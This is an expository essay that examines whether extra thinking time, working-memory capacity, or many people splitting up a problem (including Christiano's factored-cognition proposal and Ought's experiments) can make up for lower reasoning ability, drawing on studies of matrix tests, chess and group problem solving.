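A person solving a reasoning puzzle has all the information from the start, unlike a scientist waiting for the results of a drug trial, so a time limit restricts only how long the solver can think. Psychologists can remove the limit and see how much of people's failure came from a lack of time.

Suppose two people solve puzzles by the same steps, one at ten steps a second and the other at five. In one minute, the faster person can solve a puzzle of up to 600 steps, and the slower person one of up to 300. Without a time limit, the slower person can solve all the same puzzles but takes twice as long. If people differed only in speed, removing the time limit should therefore close the gap in their scores. If a gap remains, they may differ in the steps they take or in how much they can hold in mind, or some may have stopped trying.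 Speed could still be the cause, because in Salthouse's simultaneity mechanism a slow thinker loses the first parts of a problem however long she has.

In 1926, the psychologist Edward Thorndike distinguished the level of difficulty a person can reach from how fast she works. Thurstone's definition of ability, which allows infinite time, concerns only level. Gonthier (2023), in *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?*, quotes a comparison between reasoning tests and the high jump. Nobody measuring how high people can jump would set a time limit and start everyone at the lowest bar, because the best jumpers might run out of time before reaching a height that tested them.

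The comparison holds only if extra time does not raise a person's limit. This is true of jumping, since nobody can clear two metres by jumping one metre twice. But a person working on a puzzle can build on what she has worked out, so more time might raise her limit.

### Raven's matrices with and without a clock

Gonthier gave 295 French students 18 puzzles from Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a widely used test of fluid intelligence in which people pick the missing figure from eight options. He randomly assigned the students unlimited time, 20 minutes or 10 minutes. Earlier data had suggested that nearly everyone could finish at their own pace in 20 minutes, and fewer than half in 10.

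| Time allowed | Average time used | Average score out of 18 | Standard deviation of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 11.9 minutes | 10.5 | 3.4 |
| 20 minutes | 10.1 minutes | 9.2 | 3.7 |
| 10 minutes | 8.0 minutes | 8.5 | 3.2 |

Students with unlimited time outscored those with 20 minutes by about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.35) and those with 10 minutes by more than half of one (d = 0.59). The difference between the two timed groups was not statistically significant.

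But strong and weak students still scored far apart without a time limit. Scores in the untimed group ranged from 2 to 18 and were about as spread out as in the other groups. A student two standard deviations above the average would beat one two standard deviations below it by 13.7 points with unlimited time, 14.8 with 20 minutes and 12.6 with 10. If lack of time were the weaker students' only problem, the gap should have been much smaller in the untimed group. The lead of students with a large working memory over those with a small one was somewhat smaller with unlimited time (4.1 points, against 5.8 with 10 minutes), but that reduction could easily be due to chance.

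Extra time explained only part of the benefit of removing the time limit. Students with a 20-minute limit hurried from the start, spending 21 seconds on the first puzzle while the untimed group spent 30. They finished with about half their time left on average, and nearly all of them attempted every puzzle. When Gonthier compared answers that had taken equally long, students with the time limit were still right less often.

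He suggests that they checked their answers less, considered less of the information, or guessed more. They also reported using constructive matching, in which a person works out the missing figure before looking at the options, somewhat less. The average rating for this strategy fell from 6.75 out of 9 with unlimited time to 6.19 with 10 minutes. So a time limit seems to change which steps people take, as well as how many they can take.

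To remove the effect of a time limit, Borter and colleagues assumed that lack of time affected only the later questions. But in Gonthier's experiment, time pressure lowered accuracy about equally on early and late puzzles, so Borter and colleagues may have missed part of the effect.

Time limits may also affect some groups more than others. In a review of earlier research, Gonthier notes that time pressure can exaggerate the difference between younger and older children. In some studies, however, the difference between younger and older adults was about the same with and without time pressure. This suggests that slowness alone does not make older people run out of time on reasoning tests, though it could still impair their thinking in the way Salthouse describes.

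Some researchers have found that removing time pressure in mathematics helps anxious people most, while others have not. Extra time in an examination can help a student who reads slowly but understands the subject well. Her higher score would show that the time limit had hidden some of her ability, but not that extra time had enabled her to understand harder mathematics.

### How long people keep trying

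Even with unlimited time, the slowest student finished the test in about half an hour. On average, the untimed group spent 73 seconds on the seventeenth puzzle but only 45 on the eighteenth, although the puzzles get harder. Gonthier takes this as a sign that students were giving up. They got only about a third of the last six puzzles right, which means many stopped with plenty left to solve. He also mentions a few more persistent people in his laboratory who spent over an hour trying to solve every puzzle in the full test.

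Lower scorers generally stopped sooner. In the untimed group, scores correlated at 0.51 with average time per puzzle. A student scoring two standard deviations above average would spend about 26 seconds longer on each puzzle than one scoring two standard deviations below. If low scorers were simply slow, we would expect them to take longer.

The untimed students may have lacked the patience to keep working. Gonthier also asked students how much they enjoyed hard thinking, and those who enjoyed it more scored higher and, without a time limit, spent longer on each puzzle. The untimed students may also have settled on a wrong answer and seen no reason to continue. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because they could partly tell which of their answers were wrong and often moved on while still in doubt. Within this group, a student's confidence in an answer correlated with whether it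 was right at 0.47 on average.

It is hard to say how much they would have gained by staying. Students given 10 minutes cut their time most on the hardest puzzles, yet their accuracy fell no more on those than on the easy ones. Gonthier infers that people get diminishing returns from the long times they choose to spend on very hard puzzles. But this applies to an extra half-minute or so, and a student who is still stuck after two minutes might see the answer after an hour.

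### Why better reasoners can be slower

Schirner, Deco and Ritter (2023), in *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing*, found a similar pattern in data from a larger group of 1,176 young adults who had taken a 24-question matrix test without a time limit. People with higher scores were faster on separate tests of mental speed but took longer to reach their correct answers on the matrix test. The correlation between matrix test score and typical response time was 0.72.

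This correlation may have a trivial explanation. The questions get harder as the test goes on, and the test stops after five wrong answers in a row. People who do well reach more of the hard questions, which take everyone longer, so their typical response time would be higher even if they were faster on every question.

To rule this out, Schirner and colleagues compared response times on each question separately, using only correct answers. People with higher scores were faster on the first eight questions but slower on the other sixteen. Since each comparison involved only one question, the result cannot be due to high scorers having reached harder ones.

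But using only correct answers may create a different bias. On a very hard multiple-choice question, a low scorer who picks the right option may well have guessed, and guessing is quick. High scorers would then look slow because more of them had worked the answer out. Even so, the result means that low scorers were not failing hard questions because they ran out of time.

It also does not show that high scorers take each step more slowly. Someone who checks three possible rules at 10 seconds each will take longer than someone who checks one rule in 20 seconds and then guesses. A defender of the mental speed theory can say that intelligent people carry out each step faster and also take more steps when a problem requires them. Even so, these two people differ on the hard question in how many rules they check, and this is a difference in quality unless the one who guessed stopped checking because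 she could no longer keep track.

Schirner and colleagues also tried to explain the pattern with computer models of 650 of the participants' brains. Each model had 379 regions, connected according to a scan of that person's brain. They adjusted the balance between excitation and inhibition in these connections until activity in the simulated regions rose and fell together as much as in the real brain. They then linked each model to a simulated circuit that gathers evidence for two options and chooses one when activity for it reaches a threshold.

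The circuit generally took longer to choose and made fewer mistakes when its inputs were more synchronised. The models of people with higher scores tended to be slower and more accurate. A difference in how brain regions are connected could therefore make someone slower but better at a decision, without any difference in how fast individual brain cells work.

The models are much weaker evidence that this is what happens in real brains. The correlations were large only when the researchers averaged over groups of people. Among individuals, the synchrony of a model's activity had a correlation of 0.13 with the matrix-test response times of the person it represented, so the two shared less than 2 percent of their variation. A choice between two options is also far simpler than a matrix puzzle. Schirner and colleagues say that a potentially infinite number of other mechanisms could explain the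 data.

In the simple decisions that Schubert and colleagues studied, more intelligent people needed less evidence before they answered. They may answer easy questions quickly and hard ones carefully, which would require them to judge how much thought a question needs. The simulated brains in the study did not have to make that judgement.

### Fast and slow chess

Chess is useful here because the same people play it under very different time controls, which are the rules that set how long each player has to think. If two players differed only in that one thought twice as fast, she could examine twice as many lines of play as her opponent under any time control. Her advantage should still shrink in longer games if additional thought helps less and less.

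Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007) found in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill* that differences in skill predicted results less well when players had less time, both in games on an online server and in world championship matches. Giving both players more time therefore seems to help the stronger one. Another possible explanation is that fast games contain more accidental mistakes. The weaker player would then win more often by luck, even if more time did not widen the difference in how well the two could play.

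In *Selected Publications*, Chabris summarises a 2003 study in which he and Hearst used a strong chess program to find blunders in hundreds of games that 23 grandmasters played at different speeds. The grandmasters made more and bigger blunders in rapid games than in classical ones, so even the world's best players benefit from longer thought. In rapid games, they made about as many blunders when they could not see the board as when they could.

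The psychologist Fernand Gobet, in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, disputes how much thinking time matters. He reports that players made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in classical games, where they had about three minutes a move, and 6.85 in rapid games, where they had less than 30 seconds. That is an increase of about 36 percent, and Gobet argues that it would have been larger if strong play depended mainly on searching through possible moves. He thinks grandmasters mostly rely on recognising familiar patterns, which quickly shows them the few moves worth searching.

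Gobet partly acknowledges a weakness in this argument. The program counted only serious mistakes, usually moves at least a pawn and a half worse than its own choice, but he notes that top players more often lose by accumulating small errors. Counting only blunders might therefore make rapid play look considerably better than it is.

People also disagree about what counts as a small loss. In *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, Gobet and Herbert Simon report that Garry Kasparov played only slightly below his usual rating when he faced about half a dozen grandmasters at once. Van Harreveld and colleagues object that the drop was about 100 rating points, which would have moved him from first in the world to around tenth. By the standard rating formula, a player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score about 64 percent.

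More time still does little to make up for a grandmaster's knowledge. Gobet cites the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who said that the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes, which is 180 times as long. De Groot also found that world-class players focused on the promising moves much earlier than weaker experts did, but did not consider many more moves. In this report's terms, their advantage was mainly one of quality, though much of it came from years of practice.

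Weaker players gain more from extra time in some positions. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, in *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, studied about 25,000 moves from two positions that recurred in online games. In one position, a chess program found the best move with almost no search. In the other, it had to search further ahead to find the best move, which raised the estimated chance of winning by about 15 percentage points.

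More time made no difference to the quality of people's moves in the easy position. In the harder one, their moves improved at first and then levelled off. Weaker players improved most, while stronger ones already chose good moves in the fastest games. This seems to conflict with the finding that longer games favour stronger players, but both could be true because a whole game contains many positions. Weaker players may catch up somewhat in positions where they can find the best move and still fall behind in those that only strong players understand. Kuperwajs and colleagues studied too few positions to test this. Online players also choose their own time controls, so people who play slow games may differ in other ways from those who play fast ones.

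Thinking further ahead does not always lead to better play. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe an experiment with a simpler game, in which players try to get four pieces in a row. People who had more time for each move planned more steps ahead but did not play better, possibly because they also overlooked more. Examining more moves gives a player more chances to find a good one but also more to keep track of.

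Collins, in *Why Do People Make Mistakes in Chess (or Medicine or Driving)?*, reports on research by the computer scientist Ashton Anderson and colleagues, who found that the difficulty of a chess position can predict mistakes better than the player's skill or the time available. This was true even with a crude measure of difficulty, the share of possible moves that are blunders. The finding is about predicting mistakes across many positions, so time could still matter in any particular one.

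### Hours and years

Even without a time limit, these experiments tested only a small part of what a person could do with more time. A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours, or 10,000 times as long as the average student in Gonthier's untimed group spent on the test. If a copy of a student thought 1,000 times faster, a 20-minute test would last two weeks for her. But if she gave up after the same amount of thinking as the original student, she would hand in her answers in less than a second and do no better.

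Researchers could learn more by giving volunteers a few very hard puzzles, paper and several weeks, and paying them well for each solution. They would need to ask for the rule behind each answer, because anyone who kept guessing among eight options would eventually pick the right one. If the slower volunteers kept catching up, time would be a good substitute for whatever they lacked. If many of them kept trying but made no further progress after the first few days, a shortage of time would be a less likely explanation for their failures.

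Tests also prevent people from doing what they normally do when they are stuck, such as reading a book on the subject, asking a friend, or writing a program to try the possibilities. Gonthier's students could not even return to an earlier puzzle if a later one gave them an idea. Deutsch's claim that people can understand anything depends on their ability to learn and build tools, so a low score on an untimed test is not evidence against it.

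Learning could narrow the gap between people or widen it. A weaker chess player who studied for years might acquire many of the patterns that a grandmaster recognises. But if both studied equally long and the grandmaster learned more from each game, the gap would grow. To find out whether the weaker player was only learning more slowly or had a limit on what she could learn, researchers would have to let her continue until she caught up or stopped improving, which in chess could take decades.

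## Whether there is a limit on how much can be held in mind at once

A chess player may stop improving because she can't keep enough of the position in mind at once. A copy of her who thought 1,000 times faster would have the same capacity, so speed alone might not help her improve.

### Two, three and four related things

Halford, Wilson and Phillips argue in *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity* that the important limit is on how many things a person can relate at once, rather than how many she can store. Someone adding 79 and 86 in her head can set aside the result of 9 + 6 for later, but she has to use the 9 and the 6 together to get it. Halford and colleagues call the number of things she must consider together the relational complexity of the step. A task is as complex as its most complex step, so counting the peas in a box is simple even though it takes many steps.

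According to Halford and colleagues, adults can relate at most about four things at once, though they call this a soft limit because estimates vary. Saying that a horse is bigger than a mouse relates two things. A love triangle, in which two people love a third, relates three. A proportion such as 3/6 = 5/10 relates four, because working out a missing number requires the other three. *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric* reports that most two-year-olds can relate two things and most five-year-olds three.

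### Reading graphs with more and more variables

Halford tested the limit with other colleagues in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). Their volunteers were 30 academics, according to the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005). Each problem paired a bar graph with an incomplete description, which the volunteers had to complete to match the graph.

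One of the topics was cakes. People might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and more strongly for carrot cakes than for chocolate ones. Statisticians call this a two-way interaction, because the effect of freshness depends on flavour. In a three-way interaction, the difference that flavour makes would depend on something else, such as whether the cakes had icing. The researchers chose interactions because people cannot easily split them into smaller problems. They compared each interaction with a pair of simpler ones that had the same number of bars and about as many words, so that the harder problem would not be harder just because it took more reading.

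The volunteers were significantly slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones. With five-way interactions they did no better than chance. Halford and his colleagues concluded that people can handle about four variables at most.

The number depends partly on how one counts. In the earlier paper, Halford counted a three-way interaction as four related things because he included the variable on the graph's vertical axis. By that count, anyone who understood a four-way interaction was relating five things. A five-way interaction also has at least 32 combinations to compare, so the amount of information may have contributed to the failures. In *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024) compare a model that puts the limit of working memory at four units with one that puts it at seven, and say that researchers still disagree about how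 to measure it.

Boger and Franconeri (2024), in *Reading a graph is like reading a paragraph*, suspect that people can judge only one relation at a time. They showed volunteers simple bar graphs for 15 seconds each. One graph with four bars contained an oddity: a phone's battery lasted longer on video calls than on audio calls. When the two bars for that phone were apart, 58 percent of people missed the oddity, compared with 32 percent when the bars were side by side. Nobody had asked the volunteers to look for it, so the experiment measured what people notice. They might have been able to judge more than one relation at a time if they had tried.

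### Whether speed would raise the limit

If the limit exists because thoughts fade, a person who thinks faster can relate more of them before they disappear, as in Salthouse's simultaneity mechanism. In *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, volunteers averaged 4.4 seconds on problems that required them to relate two things, 7.2 seconds for three and 9.8 for four. The steady rise suggests they may have dealt with some of the relations one after another, and thinking faster would help with that.

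Other evidence suggests that the limit comes from difficulty keeping the links between things apart. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, had people remember lists of words and then tested them on a word from the list. They made more mistakes with longer lists, but their wrong answers were nearly always other words from the same list. They still knew which words they had seen but had lost track of which went where.

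Chuderski (2022), in *Fluid Intelligence Emerges from Representing Relations*, describes models in which the brain keeps such links separate by activating them at different moments in a repeating cycle. Only a few links fit into each cycle. In the fast copy, the activations and the cycle would shorten by the same factor, so the same number would fit. More would fit only if each activation became shorter while the cycle stayed the same length.

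### Relations and fluid intelligence

Chuderski reviews six experiments in which people did simpler and simpler versions of a reasoning task. In the original version, they saw pairs such as A > B, C < B and C > D, and had to work out how D compared with A. Their scores correlated at 0.55 with fluid intelligence.

The correlation persisted in some easier versions of the task. It was 0.67 when people only had to recognise one of the pairs with its letters reversed, 0.58 when they only had to find an identical pair, and 0.46 when they matched strings such as A/B, where the only difference was which way the slash leaned. It disappeared when they compared plain pairs of letters, such as AB and BA. In another study, scores on a group of simple relational tasks shared over 90 percent of their variation with scores on standard reasoning tests.

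Chuderski suggests that fluid intelligence may consist of representing the relations a task depends on correctly and maintaining that representation for as long as the task requires. He calls this a working hypothesis, and the correlations do not establish what causes what. If he is right, people may differ less in how many things they can relate at once than in how reliably they can keep track of even one simple relation. Extra time might then help, because someone who sometimes loses track can check her work, though checking would not help someone who could never grasp the relation.

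There is some evidence that extra time can partly make up for a small working memory. Chuderski cites a study in which working memory shared 100 percent of its variation with intelligence scores under a strict time limit, but only 36 percent when people had almost unlimited time. Gonthier found a similar but less clear pattern.

In *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues (2023) had 60 people solve Raven's matrices while doing a second task meant to interfere with working memory. When the second task occupied the part of working memory that controls attention, people solved fewer puzzles, and this effect accounted for 15 percent of the variation in scores. The same interference accounted for 40 percent of the variation in tests of working memory. Working memory therefore seems to affect reasoning, but the researchers conclude that other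 things must matter too.

Rules that a person has memorised can interfere with a task even when they are not in use. In *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network* (Tschentscher, Mitchell and Duncan, 2017), 36 adults memorised either two or four rules, each pairing a shape with a picture. They were shown one of the shapes, followed by about half a minute of pictures at one a second, and had to press a key whenever they saw the picture paired with that shape. Only one rule applied at a time, and everyone could recall all the rules before and after.

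The volunteers still missed more pictures when they had learned four rules instead of two. This happened mainly in the lower-scoring half, whose average IQ was 95. Parts of their brains associated with controlling attention also responded less to the pictures that mattered. The effect was small, since people missed at most a few percent of the pictures, but Tschentscher and Sauseng (2022), in *Spatio-Temporal Brain Dynamic Differences in Fluid Intelligence*, found the same pattern of mistakes in another 40 people.

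The two extra rules did not increase the number of things the volunteers had to relate at once, so Halford's limit does not explain the result. The volunteers seem to have had trouble focusing on the right rule when they had others in mind. Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012) also report in *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* that people sometimes fail to follow a rule they can recite, and that this depends on how complex the instructions are as a whole.

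### Training working memory

If a small working memory holds back reasoning, enlarging it should raise fluid intelligence. Hagemann and colleagues review attempts to do this. In an early study, people practised a task called dual n-back for about 25 minutes a day, for up to 19 days. They followed two streams of items at once and reported when an item matched the one a certain number of places earlier. Their reasoning scores improved more than those of people who did not train.

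Two later experiments also had some people practise a different or easier task, to test whether just being in a training programme raised scores. The volunteers who trained on dual n-back became much better at it but no better at reasoning than the comparison groups. In one experiment, the trained group's average scores fell on six of eight tests of fluid intelligence.

Hagemann and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 87 studies. Training raised scores by about 0.8 standard deviations on tasks very similar to the ones people had practised and by about 0.3 on other tests of working memory. On tests of reasoning, reading and arithmetic, the average gain was less than 0.1.

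Since training had only a modest effect on working memory, it could not have raised intelligence much. Another meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.72 between working memory and fluid intelligence. If that correlation were entirely causal, a gain of 0.3 standard deviations in working memory would raise IQ by about three points. Researchers found a gain of less than half this. People may also have done better on the other memory tests because they had learned useful techniques, without being able to hold any more in mind. So this kind of training seems unlikely to make people more intelligent, but the studies do not show what a much larger capacity would do.

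### Ways round the limit

People can often rearrange a problem to fit their capacity. One way that Halford and colleagues describe is to treat several things as a single unit, which psychologists call a chunk. Speed, for example, relates distance and time, but a driver can treat it as one number on a dial. A student can then define acceleration as the change in speed over time, treat that as one thing too, and define force as mass times acceleration. She can build up complicated ideas this way without relating more than four things at once.

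When people treat several ideas as a single chunk, they can't reason about how those ideas relate to each other. For example, a driver can read a car's speed as a single number on the speedometer. But to work out how the speed would change if the car covered the same distance in half the time, the driver has to think about distance and time again.

The other way is to split a problem into steps. Halford and colleagues give the example "The boy the girl the man saw met slept," which is hard to follow because the reader has to work out who saw, who met and who slept all at once. The same events are easy to follow when written as "The man saw the girl, the girl met the boy, and the boy slept."

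Writing and notation make it easier to split a problem into steps. Halford and colleagues discuss a puzzle from the psychologist John Sweller: if five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? Most people find this hard to do in their heads. On paper, they can call today day 0, which makes the day before yesterday day −2. Five days after that is −2 + 5 = 3, so day 3 is Friday. Tomorrow is day 1, two days earlier, so it is Wednesday. Each step relates at most three numbers, and the solver can write down each result instead of remembering it.

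But someone has to think of numbering the days from today. Halford and colleagues say that people feel the most strain when planning how to split the puzzle up, because they need to understand some of the relations before they can see where to split it.

### Finding the right grouping

*Cognitive segmentation and fluid reasoning in childhood* (O'Brien, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Duncan and his colleagues in which adults drew the missing figure in puzzles similar to Raven's matrices. Each figure had three features, which people could draw one at a time, so they did not have to remember the whole answer. People with low fluid intelligence still made many mistakes, even without a time limit. Most of those mistakes disappeared when the researchers split each puzzle into separate puzzles, one for each feature. *A core cognitive operation in problem solving and intelligence*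 (MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, 2021) calls the split puzzles "trivially easy".

These adults could evidently do every step but had failed to divide the problem into steps, which is a difference in quality and perhaps also in capacity. O'Brien and colleagues found that 115 children aged 6 to 10 also did better when the features were separate. But children with lower fluid intelligence did not gain more than the others, so splitting the problem did not close the gap, whereas it largely did for adults.

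In both experiments, the people who split the puzzles already knew how the puzzles worked. Boger and Franconeri likewise knew which bars to put next to each other. Halford and colleagues say that a person who cannot represent the structure of a task cannot develop a method for it unless someone teaches her. A limit on capacity may therefore matter much more to the first person who solves a problem than to those who learn the solution from her.

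Splitting a relation in the obvious way can also lose information. Halford and colleagues imagine that John played tennis at the school and football at the park, and that Mark played football at the park. Two lists, one of who played what and one of what was played where, are enough to reconstruct all three facts. But if Mark also played football at the school, the lists no longer show whether John played football there too. Giving each event its own label solves this, but whoever assigns the labels has to consider the player, the game and the place together.

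The academics who failed with five-way interactions could have calculated one on paper. If each variable has two values, there are 32 numbers, one for each combination of values. Subtracting them in pairs leaves 16 differences, then 8, 4, 2 and finally 1, which measures the interaction. This takes 31 subtractions, each relating only three numbers. Someone who followed these steps would get the right answer but might still be unable to say how the five variables worked together. A mind that could relate more things at once might see the pattern directly.

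A faster thinker could look for a useful grouping by trying many of them, but the number of possible groupings grows steeply with the number of things. There are 115,975 ways to divide ten things into groups. If an ordinary person could try one a second, a copy of her running a thousand times faster could try them all in about two minutes. With twenty things there are about 52 trillion ways, and even the fast copy would need about 1,600 years.

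## Whether many small steps or many lesser minds add up to a greater one

A million ordinary people could divide those 52 trillion groupings among themselves and try them all in under two years, and none of them would need to know what the others had tried. Most hard thinking can't be divided so easily. If it could, a crowd of ordinary thinkers, or one slow thinker given centuries, could do a brilliant person's work piece by piece.

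This idea is usually called factored cognition. *Factored Cognition*, a primer by Ought, a research organisation that ran experiments on it, defines it as splitting sophisticated reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks. In the strict version, people can solve each piece without knowing the whole problem, so someone working on part of a physics problem need not know that it concerns physics. In a company that divides its work, such as a car factory, everyone still knows what they are making.

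### A tree of people who consult each other

In *Humans Consulting HCH*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) imagines a man called Hugh who can put questions to a machine. The machine answers exactly as Hugh would if he had such a machine to consult. In effect, Hugh consults copies of himself, who can consult further copies. Christiano hoped to build AI systems along these lines by training a program to imitate what a person does in a short time and then combining many copies of it.

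If every copy passed the question on, nobody would do any work. One reader of Christiano's post describes a better strategy for proving a mathematical conjecture. Hugh doesn't know how to prove it, but he sees that it would follow from three simpler statements, so he gives each one to a copy. A copy who can prove his statement sends back the proof, and one who can't splits it in the same way.

Another reader asked what such a tree could do if it had ten levels and each person had one day to think and could ask ten questions. Christiano guessed that it might get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if the copies could pass each other both work and references to work, but said that most people were less optimistic. The reader replied that one day isn't long enough even to become fluent in calculus.

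A full tree of this size contains about 1.1 billion people, who do three million years of work between them. If each person asks all ten questions at once, they can finish in ten days. But if everyone needs the answer to one question before thinking of the next, the work takes the whole three million years.

### An insight that nobody has time to learn

Yudkowsky made a more detailed objection in an exchange with Christiano that MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published in 2018. He imagined agents who start the day knowing only arithmetic, are bright enough to learn algebra by evening, and then stop for good. He asked how a long series of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks that uses second derivatives. People can understand a second derivative by thinking of acceleration, but Yudkowsky knew of no metaphor that would explain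 the method well enough for someone to use it in a design. He thought a person who didn't know calculus would be very unlikely to invent such a metaphor.

The agents could still run a program that invents the method, just as the woman with the pencil could copy out a greater mind's proof. Yudkowsky compares them to an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine. He accepts that the whole system might then understand things that none of its members do, but the members' own understanding would contribute nothing. He isn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who each lived for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel.

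Yudkowsky also describes a program that plays Go slightly better when it runs for longer, but only up to a point. If a second program learns to start where the first one stopped, it soon reaches the same limit. He argues that combining copies of a mind works only if that mind could become very capable by thinking for long enough. Christiano agrees that his tree could do no better than one person with unlimited time, but he doesn't think this is a strong objection because he expects people to reach good enough answers eventually. Both the tree and the fast copy therefore depend on the unproven assumption that a person who kept thinking would keep making progress.

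### Whether knowledge can be split up too

Christiano defended his proposal at more length in the comments on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, a copy of the exchange on LessWrong. One reader thought some scientific problems would take a competent scientist at least a year, however people divided them. Christiano asked whether 100,000 scientists who each thought for a week, one after another (about 1,900 years of work in total), really couldn't match one scientist who thought for a year.

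The reader conceded that they probably could, but was more doubtful about scientists with only ten minutes each. A newcomer who needs a day or two to learn what the others have found can spend the rest of the week adding to it, but with only ten minutes she could never catch up. Another reader could easily imagine problems where catching up would take the whole week.

Christiano answered that nobody has to know everything. If a theory has to meet two conditions, one person can handle the first and another the second, while a third reasons about "the theory that meets both" without knowing either condition in detail. He claimed that people can divide anything they can state formally, including calculus, and that intuition only gets them to the same conclusions sooner. He said that problems might be exceptions if they require unusual creativity or complex concepts that a person has to handle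 intuitively. He suggested that a tree could replace a stroke of insight with a search through many candidate ideas, as long as its members could tell which ones were good.

The calculus example shows that people can divide knowledge once somebody has put it in formal terms. Dividing the work of discovering it may be much harder, partly because nobody knows in advance which facts will matter. An engineer may find that the best way to fix a problem with a laser is to change the software. A laser specialist and a programmer who each saw only their own part of the machine might both miss that solution.

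In 2018, Christiano expected that within a year or two there would be good demonstrations that people could break up tasks like Yudkowsky's. Two years later, he told a reader who asked that progress had been reasonable but much slower than he had hoped, and that the problems involved were easier than Yudkowsky's. In *Towards formalizing universality*, he treats it as an open question whether large enough teams of people can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning.

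### Ten minutes each

In late 2018, Ought tested a version of the idea with a relay in which 103 volunteers worked on 40 problems from Project Euler, a collection of puzzles requiring both mathematics and programming. One of the easier puzzles is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. A volunteer working alone would have needed roughly 20 to 90 minutes for a typical problem. In the relay, each volunteer had ten minutes, then handed over the notes and code to someone who had seen none of the earlier work.

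The players spent 48 hours in total and solved four problems. In the longest relay, 41 people took turns on one problem without solving it, probably because of a single wrong line of code that nobody had time to find. One player recalled that some documents ran to ten pages with no clear next step, and that reading sometimes took the whole ten minutes. The same player made the most progress when somebody had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

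This is only weak evidence against factored cognition. The players had little practice at dividing problems, and Ought didn't run a proper comparison with people working alone. Each problem received an average of 72 minutes of work, and one person working for that long might also have failed to solve some of them.

Ought (2020) later had experts divide the work. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotations. A second expert chose quotations that counted against it. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to be sound. The researchers accepted a claim only if every step passed.

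They did this for 49 claims. With the pass mark adjusted afterwards to fit the results, the judges' estimates sorted 69 percent of the claims correctly, compared with 55 percent when judges saw only the claim. This method accepted one of the 25 false claims but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. Other pass marks gave worse results, and judges often disagreed widely about the same step. Requiring every step to pass tends to reject true claims, because if judges approve a sound step four times out of five, a sound argument with four steps will pass only 41 percent of the time.

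Some of the mistakes support Yudkowsky's worry about the whole picture. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The review called the activists "rich kids" and "brats", which sounded like teenagers to someone who saw only those words. Anyone who read the whole review could tell that they were immature adults from clues such as one having graduated from college. But the clues were scattered across the review, and a rebuttal could quote only about 200 characters.

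In other cases the judges failed to notice that evidence was missing. The second expert couldn't point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations and missing evidence can't be quoted. Ought suggested letting experts explain their rebuttals in their own words, so some of these failures may have come from the rules rather than from dividing the argument.

### How errors add up

A mistake in one piece can spoil every piece that depends on it. If each step is right 99 percent of the time and mistakes are independent, 100 steps will all be right only 37 percent of the time. If each step is right 99.9 percent of the time, they will all be right 90 percent of the time. Two people may therefore seem equally reliable on short problems but differ greatly on long ones. A person who can reach the answer in ten larger steps, each right 99 percent of the time, also succeeds 90 percent of the time.

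Checking can make up for the errors that accumulate over many steps. If a checker catches nine mistakes in ten and someone redoes those steps correctly, the error rate per step falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, and the chance of getting through 100 steps without an error rises from 37 to 90 percent. But the checker must be able to recognise the mistakes. If she shares the misunderstanding that caused them, she will approve the wrong steps, and adding checkers who share it will not help.

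Long chains of thought can also be more reliable than this arithmetic suggests, because later steps sometimes reveal earlier mistakes. A mathematician who reaches a contradiction knows she has made a mistake and can go back to look for it. In a strictly divided task, the person who reaches the contradiction may never have seen the step that caused it.

### Majorities and good explanations

People can sometimes vote on an answer when none of them can check it. Suppose that 101 people answer a yes-or-no question independently. If each is right 60 percent of the time, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. If each is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority will be right about 2 percent of the time, far less often than any one member.

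Real people's errors are rarely independent, because the same questions tend to mislead them. Suppose each person has a 90 percent chance of being right on six questions out of ten, but only a 15 percent chance on the other four, which contain a trap. Each person is still right 60 percent of the time on average. But the majority will get nearly all the trap questions wrong and nearly all the others right, so the crowd also scores about 60 percent.

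A crowd can do much better if its members recognise the right answer once somebody explains it. If each of 101 people has only a 5 percent chance of solving a problem, there is a 99 percent chance that at least one of them will. The others would outvote a lone solver who couldn't show them why she was right.

In 1998, the psychologists David Moshman and Molly Geil tested students on a well-known logic puzzle. In a typical version, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The students have to say which cards to turn over to test the rule that every vowel has an even number on the back. The answer is E and 7, since only a vowel with an odd number would break the rule, but most people don't think to turn over the 7.

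Only 9 percent of students who worked on the puzzle alone solved it, compared with 75 percent of groups of five or six. If groups had succeeded only when they included someone who could have solved it alone, the figure would have been about 40 percent. Discussion therefore seems to have helped some groups find an answer that none of their members would have found alone. But everyone in the group saw the whole puzzle, and the solution was easy to understand once someone had explained it.

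### Large collaborations

In 2009, the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to work together on a new proof of a known theorem. After about six weeks, he announced that they had probably succeeded. About 27 people had written around 800 comments. This was the first Polymath project, and it is good evidence that mathematicians can pool their ideas quickly. It is weaker evidence about lesser minds, since several of the contributors were among the best mathematicians in the world, and all of them could read the entire discussion.

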